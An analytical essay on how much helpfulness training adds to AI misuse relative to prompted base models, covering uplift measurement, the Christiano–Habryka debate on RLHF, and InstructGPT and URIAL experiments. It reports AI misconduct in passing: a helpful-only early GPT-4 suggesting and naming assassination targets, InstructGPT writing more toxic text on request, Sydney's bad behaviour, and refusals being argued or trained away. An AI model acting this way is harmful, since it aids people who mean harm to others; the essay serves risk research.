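# How much helpfulness training adds to AI misuse when base models are already available

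## What helpfulness training is and what it is compared with

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies build one in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the program becomes a base model by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. The second is post-training, which usually turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Helpfulness training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to do what its user asks, and to do it well. Harmlessness training teaches it to decline or redirect harmful requests.

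An assistant trained to do what its users ask can also help people who want to commit fraud. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described one of the first such assistants, OpenAI's InstructGPT, and acknowledged that models that follow their users' intentions better are also "easier to misuse". How much easier is hard to say, because people who want to misuse a model already have other models available. Some companies publish their base models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain, and some release finished assistants in the same form. The misuse that helpfulness training adds must therefore be measured against what people could already do, and its size depends a good deal on which available model is used for the comparison.

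### What a base model does with a plain request

A base model continues text, so when the text is a request, the most likely continuation may not be an answer. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asks the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might instead get similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. That is a reasonable prediction, because on a webpage the request could easily be part of a list of such exercises.

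Ouyang and colleagues gave other examples of this. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, though, and reported that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so it had the ability but a plain request didn't reliably bring it out.

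Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. With a base model, the usual method is few-shot prompting, in which the user places a few worked examples before the request so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues made a base model behave as a general assistant by placing 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. Two of the researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the conversations without tuning them for any test. None of the conversations contained a refusal, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because doing so was part of the assistant character.

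How well a prompted base model performs depends on who writes the prompt. To set the standard for their own comparison, Ouyang and colleagues held a small competition in which two of them each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for the best opening text, and they used the winning text. Both were specialists who worked with the model professionally. Not everyone who might want to misuse a base model is likely to have the same skill.

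### What instruction tuning and RLHF change

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests with good answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the kind of answers they would want to receive, then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The trained model still predicts text, but an answer is now the likely continuation of a request, even without examples in the prompt.

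Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, it takes two steps. Contractors first rank between four and nine answers to the same request, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score. The scores have a definite meaning. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), then the estimated chance that a person prefers A is

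1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. In the next step the language model writes answers to a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. A penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned version keeps it from exploiting flaws in the scoring.

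OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) interpreted the training as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to reach by prompting alone, because the training was tiny compared with pretraining and so had limited room to teach anything new. If that is right, someone who is very good at prompting gains rather little from the assistant, while someone who is bad at it gains a lot. The reasoning may not apply to models whose post-training is much larger.

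### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model has had helpfulness training but no harmlessness training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic put this distinction into practice by collecting the data for the two aims separately. Paid workers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with ordinary written work and chose the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the worse reply.

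The judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which suggests that one trained only on helpfulness will tend to rank help with a robbery above a polite refusal. Bai and colleagues found that people could get harmful replies far more easily from models trained only to be helpful than from models trained on both kinds of data. They also noted that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. This fits the account given by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. InstructGPT was therefore closer to a helpful-only model than an assistant with refusal training is.

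Companies still make helpful-only versions, mostly for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 uses "helpful-only" for versions without safeguards and other harmlessness training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, calls for dangerous-capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, and for retraining as part of the test if the company plans to release the weights. Such versions are useful because a refusal doesn't show what a model is able to do. When Anthropic tested whether a later model, Claude Opus 5, could run influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation needs.

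A fair test of what helpfulness training adds to misuse compares the base model with a helpful-only model. Using a released assistant instead would also measure the effect of harmlessness training, which tends to reduce misuse and which users of an open-weight model may be able to undo.

### Uplift, and three things to measure it from

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that a tool brings:

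uplift = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it).

Both probabilities need precise definitions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition should follow from an explicit description of the threat, for example a lone actor with little skill and few resources, and that success can then be defined simply as finishing within a set time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to state the population, the outcome, the study period and the counterfactual, meaning what the participants had in place of the AI. Organizations in the field use "uplift" more loosely. According to the same paper, the policy institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the word for harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has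 used it for differences between successive model versions.

The comparison should subtract one success rate from the other rather than divide them, because the added successes cause the added harm. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles a person's chance of success but adds only two successes per hundred attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly points out that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, heart attacks would account for far more of the extra deaths.

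Counterfactual uplift is uplift measured against the best alternative the person would otherwise have used. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests of dangerous capabilities typically compare a model's output with what an internet search would turn up. This weaker comparison is a sensible way to measure what AI as a whole adds, but it cannot isolate the effect of helpfulness training, because a base model would also beat a search engine at some tasks. Three other baselines come closer to isolating that effect.

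One comparison is with the same base model, using few-shot prompting. Only the training after pretraining differs, so a developer can see what that training did to this particular model. This is the natural comparison for a company that has already published a base model and is deciding whether to publish the assistant too.

Another baseline is a different open assistant that the misuser could download today. This comparison measures what one more release adds, which can be close to zero even if helpfulness training is very useful to criminals, because they already get its benefits elsewhere. Companies' release policies use the term "marginal risk" for such comparisons, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as a difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates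 a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about stating which they mean.

The remaining baseline is a world in which nobody had done the helpfulness research. Researchers deciding what to work on and funders deciding what to fund need this baseline, but nobody can observe it, and estimating it means guessing how soon other people would have found the same methods. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is meaningful help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, uses a baseline that resembles this one. But a gap measured from 2021 includes the effects of later progress in pretraining as well as in helpfulness.

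### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful task. Without AI, each has a 2% chance of success. With a well-prompted base model the chance is 4%, with an existing open assistant 6%, and with a newly released one 7%. Only 100 of the 1,000 know how to prompt a base model well. The other 900 get nothing useful from it, so their chance stays at 2%. Everyone can use either assistant, and neither assistant refuses.

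| Tool available | People able to use it | Their chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 2% | 20 |
| Base model | 100 | 4% (the other 900: 2%) | 22 |
| Existing open assistant | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| New assistant | 1,000 | 7% | 70 |

The base-model row is 100 × 4% + 900 × 2%, or 4 + 18 = 22 successes. The new assistant adds 48 more. Subtracting 4% from 7% and multiplying by 1,000 would give 30, but that assumes all 1,000 people have a skill that only 100 of them have.

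The new assistant adds 10 compared with the existing one. That figure is right only if everybody knows about the existing assistant and can get it running. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) doubt that this holds in practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Misusers may not know which model would help them most, and moving from a hosted service to a model they must run themselves can take real effort. If only 500 of the 1,000 would have found the existing assistant and the rest would have gone without AI, the baseline drops from 60 to 40 and the new release adds 30.

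Without helpfulness research, neither assistant would exist. If base models would have been just as good, people would manage 22 successes a year without the research, so it adds 48 a year for as long as nobody else would have done it. If another group would have done it a year later, the research adds 48 successes in total. The company that released the new assistant can therefore truthfully say that its release added 10 successes a year, even though the research behind both assistants added 48 a year.

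Of the 48 additional successes, 3 come from the 100 skilled prompters, who go from 4 successes to 7, and 45 come from the other 900 people, who go from 18 to 63. Helpfulness training has improved the help and multiplied the number of people who can get it, and in this example nearly all the added damage comes from people who could not use the base model before. An experiment in which specialists write the base model's prompts measures the gap between 4% and 7% but does not measure the gain among the other 900.

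The number of capable users could rise above 100, however, because a good prompt is text that people can share. Askell and colleagues posted theirs online. If shared prompts raised the number of capable users to 500, the base model would yield 30 successes and the new assistant's gain would fall to 40. If all 1,000 could use the base model, the gain would be 30, as in the naive calculation.

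## The argument that helpfulness research has a misuse cost of its own

The researchers who developed helpfulness training were among the first to warn that it would also help people who mean harm. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that models which follow users' intentions better are easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation and hateful or abusive text. They thought this obedience was perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

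The year before, Askell and colleagues had raised a different worry, that the person doing the harm could be a model's developer rather than its user. Methods for training a model towards human values work whatever the values are, so a developer could use efficient methods to build systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about its own method, which replaces much of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from an AI. Each step from prompting to RLHF to this method makes it easier to train a model that does what its creator intends, including when the creator intends harm.

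*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) also treats misuse by users and misuse by designers as separate routes. Misuse by users matters more to the question of what an assistant adds to a base model, because much of the documented misuse by designers involves refusals. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on censorship, reports that China's internet regulator expects companies to keep 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Training a model to decline them is harmlessness training with a political definition of harm. Developers can use RLHF both to make models helpful and to censor them, so censorship is a harm of research on post-training, but not of making models helpful.

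These warnings indicate the direction of the effect but don't estimate its size. They appear in sections on the wider effects of the work, which machine-learning researchers often treat as a formality. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of such statements at NeurIPS 2020, which found that most authors engaged superficially and stressed the benefits. The warnings deserve some weight because they go against this habit.

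### The premises

The argument about users has four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Helpfulness training makes a model more useful to its users, whatever they want it for. Experiments that compare assistants with well-prompted base models test this, and so do trials that measure what people can do with an assistant's help.
2. Some users want to do harm. Records of misuse test this, and they also reveal which models such people choose.
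3. Harmlessness training does not reach every copy of a model, and it does not hold in every copy it reaches. Companies' release decisions and the cost of retraining an open-weight model both bear on this.
4. The other tools these people could use are worse. Comparisons with prompted base models test this too, as do comparisons with rival open assistants and estimates of what it would cost someone to train a base model themselves.

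If all four are true, helpfulness training leads to some successful misuse that would not otherwise have happened. Extending this conclusion to helpfulness research also requires that nobody else would have worked out the same methods at about the same time, which defenders of the research often dispute.

Much of the literature calls helpfulness training alignment, which can make it sound as if the training must reduce misuse. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) define alignment as acting the way the developer intended. On that definition, a better-aligned assistant is more likely to refuse a misuser. They add that work which mainly makes a model more helpful to users, good or bad, could have the opposite effect. Their example is an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had so far trained only to be helpful. When a tester played an anti-AI radical who wanted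 to slow progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, and gave names and reasons. The episode is evidence of how willing a helpful-only model can be, but not of how much it helps, because someone with that plan could find out who runs an AI company without a language model.

*Constitutional AI* says that helpfulness tends to increase harmfulness because helpful models obey harmful requests, and the same caution applies to this claim. The paper counted answers as harmful if they hurt the user or furthered a user's harmful aims. Its ratings came from crowdworkers who compared conversations, and nobody checked whether the answers would have worked.

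Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a much stronger claim. They think catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, and in many cases perhaps practically impossible, because alignment techniques make an AI system predictable and useful. Their claim concerns hypothetical systems that surpass people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They call the matter speculative and allow only that a milder version of the tradeoff might exist today. The claim looks too strong for present language models. Askell and colleagues got assistant-like behavior from a base model with just fourteen sample conversations, so the difference training makes is one of degree.

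The premise about harmlessness training has better support. InstructGPT had no such training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that where a model does have it, anyone who can use the model can try to argue it out of a refusal, and a small amount of further training can overwrite the refusals. Developers have the fewest defences when they release a model openly, because everyone then has the fullest access to it. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) expects the weakness to be hard to fix because he traces it to the same ability to learn from a prompt that makes these models useful. *Constitutional AI* was partly an attempt to make models more robust to such pressure, but it describes near-immunity as a hope for later work. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) suggests, more radically, that the better developers align a model with their own values, the easier they may make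 it for an adversary to turn it towards opposing ones.

The argument is weakest on alternatives, which may serve some misusers just as well and others much worse. The premises also don't establish the size of the effect, since all four could hold whether there are a handful of extra successful misuses a year or thousands.

### Counting the cost and avoiding it

The claim that the harm from misuse is separable from the benefits could mean that people can measure the harm separately, or that they can get the benefits without the harm. The first doesn't imply the second. A government can count road deaths without knowing what travel is worth, but counting them doesn't give it a way to have cars without deaths.

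A researcher can compare a helpful-only model with its base model without judging the value of everything else the assistant does, so counting the added misuse looks feasible. But some benefits of helpfulness training are themselves reductions in misuse, as the procedure in *Constitutional AI* shows, which complicates the count.

That procedure starts from a helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues gave the model prompts that invite harmful answers, and it typically complied. They then had it criticize its own answer against a written principle and rewrite it, often several times, and they trained a base model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, an AI model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle. Those judgements replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but people still rated helpfulness. The criticism and rewriting depend on a model that already follows instructions,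 so the final model's refusals are partly a product of helpfulness training. An estimate of how much misuse that training enables should therefore subtract some of the misuse that the refusals prevent.

That credit can't be very large if the company has also published the base model, because someone whom the assistant refuses can go back to the base model. Refusals can at best cancel the misuse that helpfulness training adds, bringing the total down to roughly what the base model already allowed. If the company has kept the base model private, the refused user has to fall back on whatever other tool is available, and refusals can at best bring misuse down to roughly the level that tool allows.

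It is harder to settle whether helpfulness research can bring its benefits without adding to misuse. The procedure in *Constitutional AI* suggests not, because it requires a helpful-only model before it can produce a harmless one. But a company can keep that model internal, as OpenAI did with the early GPT-4 except for testing. Bai and colleagues also expected that extensive prompting could make a pretrained model helpful without human feedback, though they left this for future work. If they were right, harmlessness training requires helpful behavior but not any particular method of producing it. That would also weaken the argument about misuse, because a skilled enough misuser could use prompting too.

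The amount of misuse that comes with a given level of helpfulness isn't fixed either. Anthropic's earlier assistants became more evasive as they became more harmless, and an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. Crowdworkers rated the models trained with AI feedback as less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. So a company can make a model equally helpful with less misuse, provided that users get the model with its training intact.

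Controlling access is the most direct way to meet that condition. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a company which hosts its own model can forbid some uses, watch for misuse, cut off offenders and limit how much text anyone generates. They also noted that this reduces transparency and gives more power to whoever runs the service. Guest and colleagues recommend limits on the open release of the most powerful models, to stop malicious people from removing the safeguards. A company that hosts its model can therefore keep most of the benefits and avoid much of the misuse, but it loses these controls once it releases the weights.

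Selective training could still help with open-weight models. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data and train the model to be as helpful as possible. Ball and Hackemann describe changes to pretraining as fundamental, because a model cannot produce what was missing from its pretraining unless later training or the user supplies it. Changes in post-training are shallower, and others can train them away. Ball and Hackemann are warning about censors, who can use the same filters to remove history. Filtering suits harms that depend on rare technical knowledge, but it does little about fraud or propaganda, which need the same fluent, persuasive, ordinary writing that honest users want.

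*Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes two kinds of alignment, which helps to explain why the benefit and the misuse risk stay together in those cases. A system is statically aligned with someone if its goals match that person's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the person's change. Dynamic alignment permits more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse, because the system goes along with every new step of a plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that instruction tuning looks dynamic, since it teaches a model to follow arbitrary instructions. Learning from feedback can also look static, since it fits the model to one set of preferences about how to behave, and they leave open which description is better. Helpfulness training is valuable largely because it carries over to requests that nobody anticipated, so few people would want an assistant that could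 handle only a fixed list of approved tasks, even though it would be much safer.

They do think some alignment work could in principle add nothing to misuse. One candidate is robustness research, which is meant to keep a system's behavior stable under unusual or hostile inputs without making it better at following orders. Such research provides some of the benefits of alignment work without adding to misuse, but it doesn't provide the benefits of helpfulness training.

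### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that it benefits safety research. He thinks harder problems are difficult to study until someone has implemented the simple solution and seen where it fails. Several more ambitious proposals for supervising AI reuse RLHF's components, particularly the reward model. He also values the experience researchers gain from turning ideas into working systems, which they will need for other methods.

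Critics had told Christiano that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning (here, instruction tuning) works nearly as well and cruder fixes can deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought it would also be more certain by then that other people would have developed it. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

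Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. He thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. He also doubted that others were about to do the same work, because the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with an RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

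Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. He thought RLHF had made only a modest difference between two successive OpenAI models, one tuned on good answers and the other trained with RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good dialogues without RLHF would have had a very similar effect.

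Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5%. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and they concern the release of ChatGPT as a product, of which RLHF was only a part.

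Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided some evidence while the discussion was still going on. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. He took it to have been trained with the next best method after RLHF, relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had built it. Someone suggested in reply that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since other models without RLHF did not share one of its obvious faults, repeating itself.

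The whole exchange is about commercial acceleration. In his post, Christiano answers four objections to RLHF research, none of them about the misuse of existing models, so applying his defence here takes some care.

Christiano's claim about imitation learning also applies here, but it helps the defence less than it might seem to. Instruction tuning is itself helpfulness training. If it works nearly as well as RLHF, then RLHF adds little to misuse beyond what instruction tuning had already added, but the gap between the base model and the assistant is unchanged. To show that this gap is smaller, a defender needs evidence that prompting a base model works nearly as well as instruction tuning it, and Christiano compares two kinds of training.

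His account of ChatGPT's success also applies to misuse. If convenience brought in most of the users, it may also bring in most of the misusers who could not have prompted a base model. A company could get part of the same effect by putting a chat window and a hidden prompt in front of a base model, so some of the misuse that people blame on helpfulness training may result from product design.

However, the commercial value of RLHF is a poor guide to its value for a misuser. One commenter in the thread guessed that RLHF was modestly better than imitation at producing good answers and had a larger advantage at avoiding bad ones. Another replied that it depends on the use, because someone who generates five answers and keeps the best cares little about the worst. One offensive answer in public can badly hurt a large company, while a fraudster can simply delete it. If the commenters are right,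 much of what made RLHF profitable is of little use to a fraudster.

The few days in Christiano's footnote also can't be applied directly to misuse. They refer to the arrival of powerful AI, and the date when ordinary people got a usable assistant could have moved by much more. The benefits he describes arise mostly in laboratories, where researchers can study how RLHF fails without giving the model to the public. Limiting access could therefore preserve most of what he values while reducing misuse.

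### One paper and a whole line of research

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT, would pretty obviously have done it or found something equally good. Habryka found this example weak because he thought Schulman also cared about safety and would have stopped if someone had persuaded him that the work was speeding up commercialization. Teams at other organizations, with no ties to Christiano, would have been better evidence.

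They disagree about Schulman because they imagine removing different amounts of research. If only Christiano stops, Schulman takes over and little changes, but if everyone who shares Christiano's concerns stops, Schulman may stop too. A researcher deciding whether to write a paper should consider what would happen without that one paper. A funder choosing a policy for a whole field, or a community settling its norms, should consider what would happen without the whole line of research.

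A whole field's effect on misuse can be much larger than the sum of its groups' individual effects. Take the invented example in which assistants add 48 successful misuses a year, or 4 a month. Suppose ten research groups are about to find the necessary method, each a month after the last, and that without them an outsider would find it five years after the first group would have. If only the first group gives up, assistants arrive a month later and the world avoids 4 successful misuses. If only one of the other nine gives up, nothing changes, so each of those nine can truthfully say that its own work did no harm. The ten individual effects therefore sum to 4. But if all ten groups give up, assistants arrive five years later and the world avoids 5 × 48 = 240 successful misuses, 60 times the sum of the individual effects.

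The sum of the credited effects can also exceed the total. Christiano complained that this would happen by a wide margin if one credited every important cause of AI investment as generously as Habryka credited ChatGPT. A commenter replied that such a sum is not always a mistake. If a company needed both of its founders, each is counterfactually responsible for all of its impact, so their contributions add up to twice the total. Pretraining and helpfulness training are a little like the two founders, since an assistant needs both. It therefore makes sense to ask what would happen if one of them were missing, but not what share of misuse belongs to each.

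If others would have done a piece of research anyway, doing it adds less benefit as well as less harm. Habryka remembered people who had argued both that RLHF would not speed up AI much and that their own work on it mattered because nobody else was likely to do it. Christiano's position is more consistent. He thinks doing RLHF early was valuable because it let researchers start on the next problem, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered commercially, so the early work helped research but made little difference to business. This view requires the method to become useful to researchers before it becomes useful to everyone else, and it may become useful to misusers at a different time than to companies.

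*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a post Charlie Steiner wrote a few months later, argues that safety researchers can't assume their work is too small a share of AI research to matter. He estimates that there may be a thousand AI workers for each one in alignment, but says the crowd working in any particular subfield is small. He counted about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at one large conference in 2022, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of the subfield. For the kind of robustness relevant to superintelligent AI, his rough guess was an effective crowd of ten. He calls RLHF a counterexample to the assumption that safety work makes little difference, because Christiano worked on it for safety reasons before profit-seeking researchers did.

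Steiner is nonetheless fairly relaxed about direct uses of alignment research. He suggests that a method good enough to make bad AI feasible is presumably good enough to make good AI too. By bad AI he explicitly means systems that pursue the wrong goals, not systems built by bad people. His reassurance doesn't extend to misuse, because an assistant that understands its user perfectly is no safer for the people that user wants to harm.

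Companies had their own reasons to make models helpful, which is perhaps the best argument that even the whole line of research was replaceable. Guest and colleagues warn public funders that if they fund work that mainly increases usefulness, they might only be paying for what firms would have done anyway. They advise these funders to look for the highest ratio of risk reduction to usefulness, and to consider sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards, though they concede that secrecy goes against scientific norms and will often be inappropriate. Given commercial demand, it is hard to believe that helpful models would have arrived decades later without the research, but they could have arrived a year or two later. If assistants add much to misuse, having them a year or two earlier does substantial harm.

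The collective question also changes how to interpret comparisons between assistants. A company cannot show that helpfulness research has been harmless by pointing out that its new model adds little to what criminals can already do with a rival's downloadable model, because the rival is usually a product of the same research. Ball and Hackemann describe RLHF and related methods as a predominant way of turning a base model into an assistant, and the variants they mention include group relative policy optimization, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Without the early papers, the rival assistant might not exist, or might exist only in a cruder form. Rivals also differ in what they do with a published method, which supports Andrew Critch's claim in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that the effect of a technical advance depends on who receives it and how they choose to use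 it.

Few of the people who accept that this research can be misused want to end it. Ball and Hackemann give three reasons for not calling for a halt: criminals and terrorists could use models more easily without safeguards, badly aligned chatbots have reportedly driven people to suicide, and mistakes will do more harm as systems act with less supervision. The first reason supports continuing harmlessness training, but it supports helpfulness training only to the extent that methods like the one in *Constitutional AI* need a helpful model to start from. Helpfulness training must be justified mostly by its benefits to honest users.

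## Experiments comparing trained assistants with prompted base models

How much misuse helpfulness training adds depends largely on how much better an assistant is than its own base model with a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues made the first direct measurement of this in 2022 by comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3. Both models are obsolete, but the experiment is still worth examining in detail because people judged the answers, whereas later studies have mostly used another AI model as the judge.

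### InstructGPT and GPT-3

OpenAI's contractors compared answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3 to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt that won the researchers' competition.

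To see how much of the gap the prompt closed, it helps to turn both rates into log-odds, the scale on which reward models score answers. A model that wins a share p of its comparisons has a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)):

lead over plain GPT-3 = ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

lead over prompted GPT-3 = ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90

The prompt removed 0.83 from a lead of 1.73, or about half. This estimate assumes that a single quality score describes each model, so that leads add up like differences in height. If so, people would prefer prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time. If prompting improves some qualities and training improves others, the leads may not add up. The two rates also have margins of error of 3 and 4 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the prompt removed as little as 28% or as much as 64% of the lead.

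The contractors ranked an instruction-tuned GPT-3 between the prompted model and the full InstructGPT. In his defence of RLHF, Christiano left open whether prompting works nearly as well as instruction tuning. For GPT-3 it did not, but the result depended heavily on the training data. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and the resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. The collections were largely made up of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

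The test requests probably favored InstructGPT, since they came from people who were using earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. This test may be a better guide to ordinary users, because the customers wrote the prompts for their own purposes. But they weren't a typical group, since OpenAI was still admitting customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

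Contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. A model that small needs far less computing power, which could matter a lot to someone who has to run it on their own computer. The small model wasn't necessarily as capable, since a model can follow instructions more faithfully and still know much less. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

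InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in reliability as well as manner. In tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That reliability helps people who misuse the model as much as it helps other users.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the models continue a standard set of text openings and measured how toxic the results were. When both models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. With no instruction, the two were about equal. When both were told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, at least according to an automatic scorer, so the training had made the model follow both kinds of instruction more closely.

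This is a rare direct comparison between a base model and something close to a helpful-only model on a harmful task, but the baseline is weak. GPT-3 received a bare instruction, the kind of prompt base models handle worst, and a better prompt might have closed much of the gap. People can also easily write abusive text themselves.

Bai and colleagues' finding that purely helpful models are easier to misuse shows only what harmlessness training prevents. Their tests of question answering bear more directly on what helpfulness training adds to a base model. They used seven sets of questions with known answers, covering school and university subjects, trivia and common sense. When the models saw only the question, the larger ones did better after RLHF than before it. When they saw worked examples first, RLHF made no difference, so on these tests a few examples in the prompt did as much as the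 training. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when GPT-3 had a good prompt, perhaps more because of how the answers read than because of what the models knew. However, short test questions don't cover planning or long pieces of writing, and training may help more with those.

### A prompt in place of training

Askell and colleagues had already tested how well prompting works, using their 14 sample conversations. Contractors judged about 6,000 pairs of answers from prompted models of different sizes. A prompt with one conversation seemed to work less well than the full set. The researchers left out unprompted models because these would probably not have kept to a conversation format.

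Larger models benefited more from the prompt. On two tests of writing computer code, the prompt made the smaller models perform worse, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better with it. If that trend has continued, prompting should work better on today's base models than it did on GPT-3. Askell and colleagues nevertheless expected prompting to have significant limitations. A prompt might only get a model to imitate a blend of the people whose writing it was trained on, in which case the model would never do better than they did.

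Bai and colleagues' follow-up work on RLHF used a baseline that performed about as well as this prompted model, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the best RLHF models to it. Nobody had optimized the 14 conversations in the prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got strong results from a much shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a 671-word prompt before every request, containing general instructions and three fixed examples. Each example answer opens in a friendly way, gives detailed points, often as a numbered list, and closes with a summary. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5. The helpfulness ratings were as follows.

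| Base model | Request in a simple template | URIAL prompt | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 (Meta's chat model), 4.43 (Vicuna) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

In all three cases, the prompted base model beat the version its own developer had trained. This is not strong evidence that helpfulness training adds nothing, because Meta's chat models also had harmlessness training, which made them somewhat less helpful. The largest one, for example, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of the smaller Llama 2, did better than the same base model with the URIAL prompt. The study didn't include a helpful-only version of the chat model, which would have made a fairer comparison.

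The URIAL prompt also accounted for most of the base models' safety. On requests meant to draw out harmful answers, the smaller Llama 2 scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with the simple template and 4.29 with URIAL, whose instructions and examples include declining harmful requests. Someone misusing a base model writes their own prompt and can leave those instructions and examples out.

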